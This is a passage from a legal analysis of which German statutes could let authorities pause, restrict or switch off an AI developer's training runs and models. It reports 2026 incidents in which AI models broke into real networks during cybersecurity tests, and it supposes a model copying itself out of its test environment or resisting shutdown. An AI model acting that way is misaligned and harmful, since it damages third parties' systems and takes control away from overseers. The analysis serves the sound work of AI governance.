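In a separate decision on the same day, the court recognised for the first time that children have a right to school education. It found that closing schools seriously interfered with that right, but accepted the closures because vaccination had only just begun and parliament could reasonably doubt that regular testing would work as well. The Länder had to offer distance teaching as far as they could.

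These decisions would help a parliament that wanted to pause AI development for a few months, especially if the pause depended on something measurable, such as the computing power used in training. They would help less if experts disagreed about whether there was any danger. In 2021 scientists argued about how much a curfew added, but hardly any serious scientist doubted that the virus killed people or that fewer contacts meant fewer infections.

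The Saxon judgment is a weaker precedent than it looks. Section 28(1) already covered infectious disease, and the government stretched only the list of permitted measures. To use the section against an AI model in general, officials would also have to stretch the kind of hazard it covers. The court was also lenient because Covid-19 was new. But governments have discussed the risks of advanced AI for years, so a judge might ask why parliament, which passed an act on AI in July 2026, had left the matter to a general clause.

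### Who paid for the closures

On 17 March 2022, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on whether the state had to compensate businesses for closures. The claimant had closed his hotel and restaurant in Brandenburg to guests from 23 March to 7 April 2020 under the Land's ordinance, although nobody at the business had been infected. He had received €60,000 in emergency aid and sued for about €27,000 more.

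He lost on every ground. The act compensates people whom an authority individually bars from working because they may spread a disease, and he was not one of them. It also compensates owners for losses caused by measures under sections 16 and 17, but those measures are meant to prevent an outbreak, and Brandenburg had acted to fight one that had already begun. The judges declined to extend either rule because parliament had knowingly limited them. They also refused to award compensation under unwritten principles. They reasoned that the sums were enormous and that parliament should decide how to share out such a burden, which it had done through aid programmes.

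A developer could therefore expect little compensation if parliament temporarily closed its whole industry. The developer might have a stronger claim if officials singled it out to prevent an outbreak.

### The official reviews

The act required a review by independent experts, half chosen by the government and half by the Bundestag. In their summer 2022 report, they complained that Germany had collected too little data to judge many of the measures.

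In July 2025 the Bundestag set up an inquiry commission of fourteen members of parliament and fourteen outside experts. Its final report, with its overall verdict on the closures and the law behind them, is due by the end of June 2027.

### A model that helps someone make a pathogen

The Infection Protection Act might cover one AI danger without amendment. Suppose a man in Kassel asks the example company's model how to make an influenza virus more contagious. The model gives him usable instructions and helps him when his first attempts fail. A neighbour notices the equipment in the man's garage and calls the health office.

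The act defines a pathogen as a biological agent, such as a virus or bacterium, that can cause an infection or transmissible disease in humans. The man's virus would meet this definition, but the model, the text it produced, or a computer virus would not. If he had asked for help with nerve gas, the act would not apply.

#### The man and his laboratory

Officials would have ample powers against the man. Section 44 of the Infection Protection Act requires a permit to store pathogens or work with them, and he has none. To get one, he would need a relevant degree and at least two years of supervised practice. Working with pathogens without a permit is a crime, and the War Weapons Control Act separately punishes anyone who develops biological weapons.

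Officials could act without waiting for a trial. Under section 16 they can enter the garage, take samples and demand information. If objects there carry a notifiable pathogen, officials can destroy them under section 17 if no other measure is enough, and close the room until they have finished. If the man may have infected himself, they can isolate him and bar him from certain work.

Registered laboratories are under closer supervision. They must notify the authority 30 days before they start working with pathogens, and they may pass pathogens only to people entitled to have them. Section 49(3) requires the authority to forbid the work if there is reason to fear for public health, for instance because the rooms are unsuitable.

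These rules could also affect the example company. Some developers test whether a model helps beginners with real laboratory work. If the company ran such a test with a pathogen, somebody would need a permit, and only a natural person can hold one, according to *Tätigkeiten mit Krankheitserregern*, a leaflet by the Hessian county Landkreis Marburg-Biedenkopf. The authority could stop the experiment while the company kept selling access to the model, which would be unfortunate if the experiment was a safety test.

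#### The developer

Any order against the company itself would have to rest on section 16(1), a general clause for the time before an outbreak. If facts exist that can lead to a transmissible disease, or officials have reason to assume such facts exist, the authority takes "the necessary measures" against the resulting dangers. The section does not specify whom the measures may affect.

Officials could argue that such a fact exists once a model has taught a layman to make a dangerous virus, and that other users could ask it the same question tomorrow. They could demand records and technical documents and order the company to block such requests. Few German officials can act against a company as quickly. The order would bind immediately, even if the company sued. If there was no time to wait for the competent authority, the local health office could issue the order itself, and it would stand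 unless that authority cancelled it within two working days.

The company would reply that the act covers germs and the people, animals, objects and water that carry them, and that a model carries no germs. For a model's answer to lead to an epidemic, a person would still have to obtain materials, succeed in the laboratory and release the virus. Police law normally expects officials to act first against whoever causes the danger directly, which in this case is that person. The company might add that EU law on AI models rules out orders from a health office.

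No German court has decided such a case. A narrow order would seem to have a reasonable chance of being upheld if officials could document what the model had done and the company refused to fix it, since the company would then be knowingly contributing to the danger. An order to shut down the whole service would be defensible only if the company could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

Before a model is released, officials would need test results showing that people without training can make a pathogen with its help. With such results, an order against publishing the model for download might be easier to justify than a shutdown, because a release can't be undone.

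During training there would usually be no such facts. The authority could ask questions, but a general worry that a larger model might be more capable in biology would hardly satisfy section 16 unless tests of an unfinished version had already shown the ability.

The government of Hesse could also issue an ordinance for all developers in the Land under section 17(4), which sets the same conditions as section 16. The ordinance could, for example, forbid them to offer models that give instructions for making pathogens more dangerous. Given the Saxon judgment, a court might tolerate such a ban for some months while parliament prepared a proper statute.

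Because such orders would aim to prevent an outbreak, the company, unlike the hotel owner in Brandenburg, could claim compensation under section 65. The section excludes owners whose property carries or may carry pathogens, but servers do not carry them. A court would probably still hesitate to compensate a company when its own product had created the danger.

If the man's virus had already spread, section 28 would also apply, but would be of little use against the developer. Measures under section 28 have to stop the disease from spreading, and switching off the model would not. A general closure of businesses would send the company's engineers home, but the servers in Hesse would keep answering requests.

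## The takeover of energy companies in 2022 and the foreign trade law

In 2022 the German government took control of several energy companies, without buying them or closing them down, by making the Federal Network Agency their trustee. The agency could then vote in the owners' place and give the managers instructions. A trustee with the same powers at the example company could end a training run by emailing an instruction to its managers. The government based the first takeover on the Foreign Trade and Payments Act (Außenwirtschaftsgesetz), which applies to every industry and so could plausibly be used against an AI developer.

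### Gazprom Germania

Gazprom Germania, the German subsidiary of the Russian gas company Gazprom, traded gas and operated pipelines and storage sites. The law firm Raue's briefing *GAZPROM Germania under state control and now?* (2022) describes how the subsidiary changed hands a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 25 March 2022 its Russian parent transferred all the shares to another company in St Petersburg. Six days later a firm named Palmary acquired 0.1 per cent of that company. This gave Palmary control, because the company itself held the other 99.9 per cent, and shares a company holds in itself carry no votes. German officials could not tell who was behind Palmary. On 1 April the new owner decided to liquidate Gazprom Germania.

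Buyers from outside the EU must notify the federal economics ministry before they acquire critical infrastructure in Germany. Until the ministry clears the purchase, it has no legal effect and the buyer may not use its voting rights. Palmary had not notified the ministry. On 4 April the ministry appointed the trustee under section 6 of the act. It announced that it had done so to secure the gas supply and to stop the buyer from making irreversible changes before officials had examined the purchase (BMWK 2022).

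The order suspended the shareholders' voting rights and gave them to the Federal Network Agency until 30 September 2022. The agency could dismiss and appoint managers and give them instructions, and the managers needed its approval to dispose of the company's assets. Raue concluded that the agency had all the powers of a sole shareholder except the right to the profits. The order took effect immediately. The ministry had consulted the foreign office, the finance ministry and the central bank, but it didn't need a vote in parliament or help from a Land.

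Tietje (2022), in *Eine “treue Hand” für schwere Zeiten*, found the takeover politically convincing but legally doubtful. Section 15 of the act provides for a trustee while officials examine a purchase, but it requires the government to regulate this by ordinance, which it had never done. The ministry instead used section 6, which allows orders in individual cases. Tietje argued that parliament had added this power in 1992 as a narrow exception for when an ordinance would take too long. In his view, the ministry could not use it to enforce restrictions already found elsewhere in the act.

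The ministry could reply that this was exactly such a case, since the owner might have dissolved the company before an ordinance was ready. That risk explains why the ministry acted quickly, but not how a power to restrict "transactions or actions" extends to giving all the owner's voting rights to a federal agency.

In May 2022 parliament amended the Energy Security Act (Energiesicherungsgesetz) to allow the appointment of trustees, and on 17 June the ministry issued a new order that based the trusteeship on this act instead. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management*, the trusteeship ended on 15 December. By then the Federation had taken over the company completely.

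### Rosneft's refineries

Two German subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft controlled almost 12 per cent of Germany's refining capacity. Their most important holding was in the refinery at Schwedt, near the Polish border, which supplies north-eastern Germany and Berlin's airport. The refinery processed Russian crude oil from the Druzhba pipeline.

The subsidiaries were not under EU sanctions, but banks and insurers were refusing to deal with them. In March 2022 one subsidiary asked the ministry for help and warned of insolvency. In August the ministry received confidential reports that the Russian parent wanted up to six months' payment for oil in advance. This would have used up the subsidiary's entire cash reserves of about €1.8 billion. Employees had already received three months' salary and heard that they would get no more during that time.

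On 14 September the ministry put both companies under trusteeship until 15 March 2023, using section 17 of the Energy Security Act. The Federal Network Agency received much the same powers as at Gazprom Germania. Section 17 sets three conditions:

- The company, or one connected to it, operates critical infrastructure in the energy sector.
- There is a specific danger that without a trustee it will fail to do its part in supplying energy.
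- This threatens the security of supply.

Rosneft sued, and the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) dismissed the case on 14 March 2023, the day before the order expired. The act makes this court the first and last instance, which saves years of litigation. The judgment, *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über inländische Tochterunternehmen des Rosneft-Konzerns*, is the most useful German ruling on taking control of a company in a crisis.

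The ministry had not given the owners a hearing. Hesse lost the Biblis case because of the same omission, but here the court accepted it. An authority may skip the hearing only if even the shortest deadline would very probably make its order come too late. The subsidiary's managers had warned that Russia might retaliate against a trusteeship, and the ministry had evidence that the parent was trying to withdraw money. The owners could have used a few days' notice to empty the accounts. Officials who wanted to stop the example company from sending its model abroad would have an even stronger case for skipping the hearing, since copying a file takes much less time than moving €1.8 billion.

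To assess the danger, the court applied the sliding scale of police law and cited its own 2002 judgment on dangerous dogs. Because the energy supply is so important, a fairly low probability of disruption was enough, though a mere possibility was not. The company didn't have to be at fault. A developer's lawyers would point out that the ministry had much firmer evidence than a worrying test result, because Russia had already stopped gas deliveries through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline and the refinery had no adequate replacement for Russian oil.

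The government argued that companies controlled by the Russian state could not sue. The court rejected this because German company law gives shareholders voting rights regardless of where they are based or who owns them, but it left open whether Rosneft could rely on basic rights. The example company's foreign parent could therefore challenge a trusteeship, even though it cannot invoke occupational freedom.

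The court found no expropriation either. Rosneft kept its shares and could still sell them, but the trustee could not sell them. The trustee could sell company assets only where this preserved the company's value. The owner had to accept these limits for six months without compensation (Bundesverwaltungsgericht press release, *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über deutsche Rosneft-Töchter ist rechtmäßig*, 2023). *Rosneft am Ende?* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) nevertheless describes many questions of constitutional, EU and international law as still open.

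### Why the Energy Security Act does not help

Section 17 applies only to the energy sector, though Parliament could have included others. The definition of critical infrastructure that it borrowed from the IT security law also covered information technology, telecommunications, health, water and finance, as the text in TH Wildau's *Gesetz zur Sicherung der Energieversorgung* shows. The court relied on section 17's narrow scope when it held that the provision was precise enough to be constitutional.

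There might be an exception if the example company built a gas power station for its data centre, large enough to count as critical infrastructure. If the power station was about to fail, the ministry might be able to appoint a trustee. But section 17(5) requires the trustee to keep the company running for the sake of the energy supply, so a trustee who used the position to shut down an AI model would be abusing it.

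The act also lets the government ration energy, including electricity, when supplies are at risk. Like the wartime securing laws, this power could interrupt a training run in Hesse, but only if there was a real shortage.

### The trusteeship of 2026

In February 2026 parliament wrote a third trusteeship into law, this time in the Foreign Trade and Payments Act. The EU had banned transactions with Rosneft and its subsidiaries but exempted subsidiaries under a public trusteeship. Germany also needed a solution for American sanctions, because its exemption from them was due to expire on 29 April, according to Rigzone's *Germany to Tweak Rosneft Trusteeship to Avert Sanctions*.

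The new section 6a covers only German companies that fall under one particular EU ban on dealings with Russian state-controlled firms, so the ministry could not use it against the example company unless the company's parent were such a firm. If the section did apply, it would be a convenient tool against a developer. Under the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Anpassung von Straftatbeständen und Sanktionen bei Verstößen gegen restriktive Maßnahmen* (2026), the ministry can skip the hearing if a hearing would defeat the purpose of the order, and a lawsuit does not suspend the trusteeship. The trusteeship has no fixed end date, only a review every six months.

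Trusteeship is also meant to preserve the company. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2026) explains that the trustee's measures must be necessary to continue the business. They may include major strategic decisions, as long as the company keeps its character. A trustee could perhaps make an AI developer invest more in security, but could hardly turn it into a company that no longer develops AI.

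The ministry moved the Rosneft companies to section 6a indefinitely on 27 February. Rosneft is suing again. The Green politician Michael Kellner thinks expropriation would have been legally safer, according to osna.fm's *Rosneft Sues German Government Over Control of PCK Refinery*.

### Sections 4 to 6 of the foreign trade law

The older sections of the act have no such limits. Under Section 1, trade with foreign territories "is, in principle, not restricted", according to the English version in Respectus' *Aussenwirtschaftsgesetz (AWG) v. 6. Juni 2013*. The following sections set out the exceptions.

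Section 4 of the foreign trade law lets the government restrict foreign trade by ordinance to protect listed interests, including Germany's essential security interests, its foreign relations, and public order or security in Germany or another EU country. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages also quote a ground concerning vital supplies, such as medicines. The government does not need the Bundesrat's consent, but the Bundestag has four months to demand an ordinance's repeal.

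**Section 5** gives examples, mainly weapons, goods used to make them, and foreign takeovers of German companies. The list is not exhaustive.

Section 6 of the foreign trade law lets the ministry issue an order in an individual case to avert a danger to one of the interests in section 4. The order lapses after six months unless the government turns it into an ordinance, which is probably why the ministry limited its April order for Gazprom Germania to 30 September.

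The act does not define "essential security interests". Lawyers usually take the phrase to cover external and internal security, and courts give governments some freedom in judging such matters. Public order or security is a stricter ground because it comes from EU law, where it requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that protecting Hungary's gravel supply did not justify blocking the sale of a quarry company to a foreign-owned buyer. This ground would be much easier to establish for an AI model that can help attackers break into power grids.

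An order under section 6 also requires a danger in the individual case. The Bundestag committee read the equivalent phrase in section 6a as police law uses it. Section 4 has no such requirement, so the government could act against a less certain threat by issuing an ordinance for all developers. This would take longer than an order but would not need a new statute.

All three sections concern foreign trade, so the ministry can use them only to restrict dealings with other countries. The example company has such dealings through its foreign parent, its foreign customers and its processors, which were probably imported.

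### Keeping the model in Germany

The ministry could probably forbid the example company from sending its model weights to its parent. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has a copy can run the model without the company's help. Sending them abroad counts as a dealing with a foreign country even if nobody pays for them. The ministry would still have to explain why the transfer, and not just the model, endangered Germany. That would be fairly easy if the parent planned to publish the weights or was under the influence of a hostile government. It would be harder if the parent was an established company in an allied country with better security than the data centre in Frankfurt.

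Such an order is most useful before the parent company has a copy. Many companies would back up a training run in several places from the first day, in which case the order would come too late.

An order against online access from abroad would rest on similar reasoning, because selling a service to foreign customers is foreign trade. The company would have to block connections from other countries, although users could disguise their location. The legal case for the order would be weaker for customers in France or Italy, since EU law protects the freedom to provide services across borders. German customers could keep using the model, including any who meant to do harm with it.

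Neither order would stop the training run. At most, the company would lose income or reconsider whether to finish a model it could sell only in Germany.

Officials who wanted to go further could target the cross-border elements of the training itself. They could forbid the parent's engineers to log in to the servers from abroad, or restrict the parent's payments to its subsidiary. If the German company was training the model under contract for its parent, the ministry could try to prohibit the training, arguing that it was a service to a foreign customer. The wording of section 6 permits this argument. A judge who shared Tietje's view that section 6 is a narrow exception would probably ask whether the foreign customer was the ministry's real concern. If the ministry would have found the same run just as dangerous under German ownership, its use of the foreign trade law would look like a pretext.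 The company might also avoid the prohibition by changing the contract so that it trained the model on its own account.

### Export control

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 requires licences for exporting goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. In Germany, exporters apply to the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control. The regulation suits AI in one respect, because its definition of exporting includes sending software or technology electronically to people outside the EU or making it available to them online.

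Most of the licensing rules apply to items on a common EU list. But under Article 9, member states can also require licences for other dual-use items for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism, according to notes published by the Austrian Parliament. Germany did this in 2024 for quantum computers and some chip technology. The federal government could add the weights of certain AI models to its national list in the same way, by ordinance. It would have to define which models are covered, perhaps by the computing power used in training or by dangerous abilities found in tests.

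A licence requirement would be more durable than an order under section 6. It would also change the default, because the company would need permission before sending the weights to its parent. But EU export control generally exempts software that is already public, so a single leak could make the requirement useless. The government would also have to decide whether uploading a model for anyone to download counts as an export. The wording about making software available outside the EU suggests that it does. Officials would then have a way to block publication, which could be the most valuable use of the foreign trade law against a developer.

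In the United States, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A presidential order that month had asked companies only for voluntary cooperation and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

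A German ministry would find this harder to copy. American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The German act classifies people and companies by where they are based, so an Indian engineer who lives in Frankfurt counts as a resident. A developer that has to exclude foreigners everywhere may find it easiest to switch a model off, but one that only has to exclude users abroad can keep serving customers at home. The American episode also concerned models already in use, and did not establish that an export law can stop a training run.

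### Investment screening

Foreign trade law already mentions AI in the rules on takeovers. A 2019 EU regulation lets member states screen foreign investments and lists artificial intelligence among the critical technologies they may consider. In 2021 Germany extended the list of companies whose sale to non-EU buyers requires notification. The new entries include developers of AI products that could be used for automated cyberattacks, targeted disinformation through impersonation, or certain kinds of surveillance.

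If the example company's parent had bought an existing German start-up of this kind, the ministry could have prohibited the purchase or attached conditions, such as keeping the weights in Germany. But the parent founded the company itself, and setting up a new subsidiary is not an acquisition. These powers would apply only if the parent sold the company or its essential assets to another investor from outside the EU. While the ministry examined the sale, the parent could not hand over certain sensitive information, which might well include the model.

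Investment screening can stop a dangerous buyer from acquiring a dangerous model, but it gives officials no grounds to intervene if the current owner trains the model carelessly.

### A trustee at the example company

Managers of a GmbH have to follow the shareholders' instructions, so a trustee who held the parent company's voting rights could tell them to pause the training run and let government experts test the model. Such a trusteeship is the only measure under the foreign trade law that would directly stop training in Germany. It would also work without the government of Hesse or its police, at least as long as the managers obeyed.

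The Gazprom Germania order is the only real precedent, and it is a doubtful one. The 2023 judgment concerned Rosneft and the Energy Security Act, so it did not settle Tietje's objection. Parliament has since written explicit trusteeship rules for energy companies and for companies under the Russia sanctions, which suggests it did not think section 6 was enough alone. The facts also differ, because Palmary had acquired Gazprom Germania without clearance and was about to dissolve it, whereas the example company's parent has lawfully owned it from the start.

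The ministry would have its best case if the parent told the managers to send the nearly finished model abroad despite an export ban. A trustee would then be preventing a specific cross-border act, and might argue that the training run had to pause until the weights were secure. A court could accept a pause of a few weeks on that basis. If the pause continued after the weights were secure, the ministry would be using a foreign trade power to regulate AI training.

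The parent could also retaliate, as Russia did in May 2022 when it sanctioned Gazprom Germania and cut off its gas. An AI company's parent might lock the trustee out of the source code, revoke passwords and recall its engineers. Such retaliation would defeat the purpose of a trusteeship at an energy company, because the trustee has to keep the business going. It would matter less to officials who only wanted to stop the computers in Frankfurt, although a parent with a recent copy of the model could resume training abroad.

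## Police powers and cybersecurity law against a dangerous computer system

Every Land has a police act with a general clause that requires only a danger, whereas an order under foreign trade law requires a link to another country and an order under the Infection Protection Act requires a pathogen. Officials who believed that the example company's model was about to cause serious harm could therefore act the same day.

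### Hesse's general clause

In Hesse, section 11 of the Public Security and Order Act (HSOG) lets public-order authorities and the police "take the necessary measures" to avert a danger to public security or order that exists "in the individual case". Public security includes private rights, the legal order and the working of state institutions, so it covers both a hospital's patient records and a ministry's email.

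The clause applies only where the act has no more specific rule. To seize the company's servers, officers would have to use section 40, which requires a present danger, meaning harm that has begun or is about to begin.

Under section 2, in the copy on policinglaw.info, the police and the public-order offices are also a fallback, stepping in only where another authority responsible for the danger cannot act, or cannot act in time. This could happen at night, when the police may be the only authority available.

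Officials normally have to direct their measures at whoever is responsible for the danger. Section 6 covers people whose conduct causes it, and section 7 covers people who own or control a dangerous thing, in both cases regardless of fault. If a customer told the model to attack somebody, the company could argue that the customer alone caused the danger, but it would still control the machines the attack came from.

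The owner of the data centre only rents out the space, so he counts as a bystander. Section 9 allows an order against a bystander only if the danger is present and considerable, orders against the people responsible would be hopeless or too late, the authorities cannot avert the danger themselves, and the bystander can help without serious risk to himself. If the company's managers did not answer their phones and the officers did not know which cables to pull, the officers could order the owner to cut the company's power. He could claim compensation from the Land afterwards.

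Section 11 sets no maximum duration, so an order can last for months if the danger does. Under section 4, officials must lift it once the danger ends, the order has achieved its purpose, or it has clearly failed. The company may also propose a different remedy under section 5, and officials must accept it if it works equally well and does not burden the public more.

The Bundestag could not enact a federal version of section 11, because the Basic Law lets the Federation legislate only on particular police subjects, such as border protection and, since 2006, the prevention of international terrorism by the Federal Criminal Police Office (Bundeskriminalamt, BKA). According to news.osna.fm, terrorism was for years the only field in which the BKA could act to prevent harm, and in other cases it could only investigate crimes. The BKA's president, Holger Münch, called this restriction "no longer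 timely".

### A model that breaks into other networks

In 2026 AI developers reported that their own models had entered other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had also entered real companies' systems during tests (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's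 AI*, September 2026).

Suppose the example company makes the same mistake in Frankfurt, and the model it is testing gets into the network of a hospital in Giessen. Section 11 would clearly apply, because harm has already begun and officials need not prove that anybody committed a crime or explain why the model behaved as it did. The police could order the company to disconnect the test machines from the internet immediately, and the company would have to obey even if it sued.

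A wider order would be harder to defend, because halting a training run on other machines is not necessary if disconnecting the test machines ends the intrusion. The company might also find and correct the configuration error before officials issued the order. To keep the tests suspended, officials would then need facts suggesting that the intrusion could happen again.

Findings like Anthropic's would help officials. A configuration error explains how a model reached the internet, but not why it carried on after seeing signs that the targets were real. An official could reasonably demand that the company investigate this before it resumed testing. After several such incidents at one developer, a court would probably accept quite a long suspension of testing.

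If customers were already using the model, officials would have to consider whether the company could switch off only the model's ability to operate other computers on its own. If the company could not do this reliably, officials could close the whole service.

All of this works only while the model is running in Hesse. If it had copied itself to a rented server in Bavaria, the Frankfurt police would have to ask the Bavarian police for help. If the server were abroad, they would have to rely on foreign authorities.

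### What the CERN decision adds

Section 11 is much harder to apply to a training run that has harmed nobody, even if experts warn that the run might produce an uncontrollable system. The closest German authority on fears of this kind is the Constitutional Court's decision of 18 February 2010 on the particle collider at CERN. Three judges declined to admit the complaint, so the decision carries less weight than a judgment by a full senate.

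The complainant, a German living in Zurich, wanted the German government to use its influence at CERN to limit the collider's collision energy to what older accelerators had already reached. She did not want the collider closed. She believed that, in the worst case, the Earth had less than five years left, and she argued that the government had to intervene until experiments had refuted this warning.

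The Bundesverfassungsgericht started from the state's duty to protect life under Article 2(2). The state breaches this duty only if it does nothing, or if its precautions are plainly unsuitable or far from adequate. But officials who must decide based on uncertain forecasts have a heightened responsibility, especially where the science is unexplored, and must gather as much information as they can.

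Several passages would encourage an official worried about AI. The state's duty to protect follows the same sliding scale as police law, so early signs of developing harm can be enough to trigger it when many people could suffer severely. The judges held that a scientific project's potential for apocalyptic harm must be "practically excluded" according to the state of science and technology. The state must take suitable precautions if scientists discuss a comprehensible way a catastrophe could happen, or if experts cannot completely rule one out.

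The company's lawyers would quote the rest of the decision. A person who wants the state to act must first show that a danger exists, and isolated warnings do not oblige officials to investigate further or disprove them. To be coherent, a warning must address the counterarguments and describe a causal chain that others can check independently. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a catastrophe it might cause.

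The complainant failed this test because she relied on ideas that nobody had published or even worked out in outline. The few scientists who thought the disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, while most scientists considered those models refuted. The judges also distinguished her case from the older nuclear cases, in which everybody agreed radioactivity was lethal and disputed only whether engineers could control it.

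AI falls somewhere between the two. Nobody has shown that a large training run will produce a system that escapes human control, but the warnings do not come only from a few outsiders, and researchers can test some of the steps they describe. One such step, a model entering other people's computers while pursuing a task in ways its developer did not intend, has now happened. Other steps remain more speculative, such as a model keeping itself running for long while people try to shut it down. I think a carefully documented warning about a particular run would have passed the judges' test of coherence.

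Passing that test would not decide the matter, because the judges let the executive weigh scientific opinions and checked only whether it had done so responsibly. On 7 October 2026 the federal government and the TÜV, Germany's technical inspection association, were publicly optimistic about AI, and n-tv's *Bundesregierung warnt, aber der Weltuntergang fällt derzeit aus* (2026) summed up their view as no AI apocalypse for the time being. As long as the government holds such a view after a serious assessment, a citizen who sued to stop the training run would probably lose. If the government changed its mind, officials would still depend on section 11 and the word "danger", because the duty to protect does not replace a statute.

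### Two readings of danger

On the narrow reading, danger means a concrete danger as defined in Article 11 of Bavaria's police act, the *PAG*, which requires harm to be sufficiently probable in the individual case. A disputed forecast about an unfinished model does not meet this standard. The 2002 judgment on dangerous dogs supports the narrow reading because it left precautions against a mere suspicion to parliament. A democratic argument for this reading is that a city's public-order office should not decide whether Germany allows a technology.

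On the wide reading, the sliding scale means that even a small probability of millions of deaths is enough. Supporters of this reading could add that the duty to protect described in the CERN decision would mean little if officials had no power to fulfil it. They could also argue that an uncontrollable system might leave no opportunity to intervene once the danger was obvious to everybody.

The narrow reading is more convincing for any lasting stop, partly because Bavaria later added Article 11a to the *PAG*, which lets the police act against an "impending danger" before a danger in the ordinary sense exists. Bavaria would hardly have needed this article if the ordinary clause already covered such cases, and section 11 of the Hessian act contains no such extension.

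Even if the company moved to Munich, Article 11a would be hard to apply, because a company that trains a model for sale is not preparing an attack. The article requires the police to expect attacks of considerable intensity or effect in the foreseeable future, and to infer this from a person's conduct or from preparations for a specific kind of event.

The wide reading is more persuasive when officials want to pause training for only a few days. Suppose two researchers showed the Frankfurt authorities test results in which the partly trained model had repeatedly tried to copy itself out of its test environment. An order to save the model's current state, pause training and let outside experts repeat the tests would burden the company little, and a court might well uphold it.

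### What the cybersecurity agency may order

The Federal Office for Information Security (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, BSI) knows far more about computers than a public-order office does. The BSI Act of 2 December 2025, which implements an EU directive on network security, requires companies in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure to secure their systems and report serious incidents. The BSI can order these companies to correct deficiencies.

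The Frankfurt data centre would probably fall under these rules if it is large enough, and the example company might too if its online service counts as cloud computing. The BSI could then require the company to protect its model weights better against theft. This would be worthwhile, but the rules protect a company's systems from outsiders and do not let the BSI forbid a company to train a model that might endanger others.

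Section 17 of the act comes closer. It lets the BSI order the provider of an online service to put the necessary protection in place if the service is so badly secured against intrusion or disruption that it seriously endangers many users' systems. The BSI could use this power if criminals had hijacked the example company's service and were infecting customers' computers through it, but not if the service was secure and the model itself was the problem.

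Under section 11 of its act, the BSI can also send specialists to help an affected institution, but only if the institution or an authority responsible for it asks. The hospital in Giessen could request such a team if it were a covered institution. The specialists would clean up the hospital's network but would have no authority over the company that caused the trouble.

Another new power will let the BSI have insecure products taken off the market (Löw 2026, *CRA-Gesetz*). It comes from a law the Bundestag passed in October 2026 to implement the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices. These requirements could cover a model that customers download as part of a program. But they concern weaknesses that attackers can exploit in the product, so a secure program that was very good at attacking other computers might still meet them.

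The law on critical facilities of early 2026 adds little. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026) describes its purpose as strengthening essential services in at least ten sectors against dangers that include those outside IT security. The underlying EU directive covers threats such as floods and sabotage, and leaves digital infrastructure mostly to cybersecurity law. The German law could help a waterworks withstand an attack by an AI system, but it provides no grounds for closing a data centre because of the computations it runs.

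### The new federal power to switch off a system

In November 2026 parliament approved a power that seems well suited to a dangerous AI model. Under the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), the BKA may prohibit the operation of a computer system that poses a danger. The Federal Police receive the same power for their own tasks, such as protecting railways and borders.

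Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt had pushed for the law since 2025. In his speech at the first reading on 25 June, he called it a switch from investigation to defence (Dobrindt, *Rede des Bundesministers des Innern, Alexander Dobrindt, zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit*, 2026). The Bundestag adopted it on 12 November with the votes of the Christian and Social Democrats (*Germany reinforces cyber-attack defence*, 2026), and the Bundesrat then consented (dpa-AFX, *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu*, 2026). Under the bill, the law takes effect the day after its promulgation.

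#### When the BKA may act

The BKA becomes responsible in three situations, which follow subjects that belong to the Federation anyway:

- The danger is serious, and German officials can avert it only together with foreign or international authorities.
- The danger threatens the functioning of federal authorities or institutions.
- The danger, or the response to it, could affect Germany's defence or its position among other states.

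An intrusion into one hospital in Giessen would normally remain a matter for Hesse, although the Hessian police could ask the BKA for technical help. A malicious package in a software repository that programmers use worldwide would be more likely to qualify, because the bill counts a danger as serious if, among other things, it threatens the systems of a large number of people and the public at large.

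The danger must also be that someone will commit one of seven computer crimes, including unauthorised access to data and computer sabotage. All seven require intent, but a model cannot commit a crime, and in the incidents of 2026 the developers had not wanted their models to enter real systems. The company could therefore argue that there was no danger of a crime, a difficulty the drafters may not have considered.

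The BKA would reply that preventive police work aims to avert harm, and that police lawyers usually disregard the offender's guilt. No court has decided this for an AI system. The problem would largely disappear once the company knew about the break-ins, because managers who kept the model running and accepted further intrusions could be acting with intent themselves.

#### What the BKA may do

Besides banning the operation of a system, the BKA may block or redirect its data traffic. It may also read, change or delete malicious programs and "other" attack tools on the system, if necessary without the owner's knowledge. If a model was carrying out the attack, its weights could arguably count as such a tool, and the BKA could then delete them. Few other powers in German law are as drastic against a developer. Deletion would still have to be proportionate, and a court would ask why disconnecting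 the servers was not enough.

Under the bill, the BKA can ban a company's system without a judge's permission. A court order is required only for certain intrusions into systems that people use privately, such as a personal laptop. The BKA can also forbid the company to tell those affected about the measure while secrecy serves the defence or an investigation. Ignoring the ban can cost up to €500,000, a small sum for a large AI developer, but the BKA may also seize servers.

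Under the bill, lawsuits against certain BSI orders to internet registries do not automatically suspend those orders. The bill has no such rule for the BKA's ban, so the BKA would have to order immediate enforcement unless the exception for urgent police orders applied.

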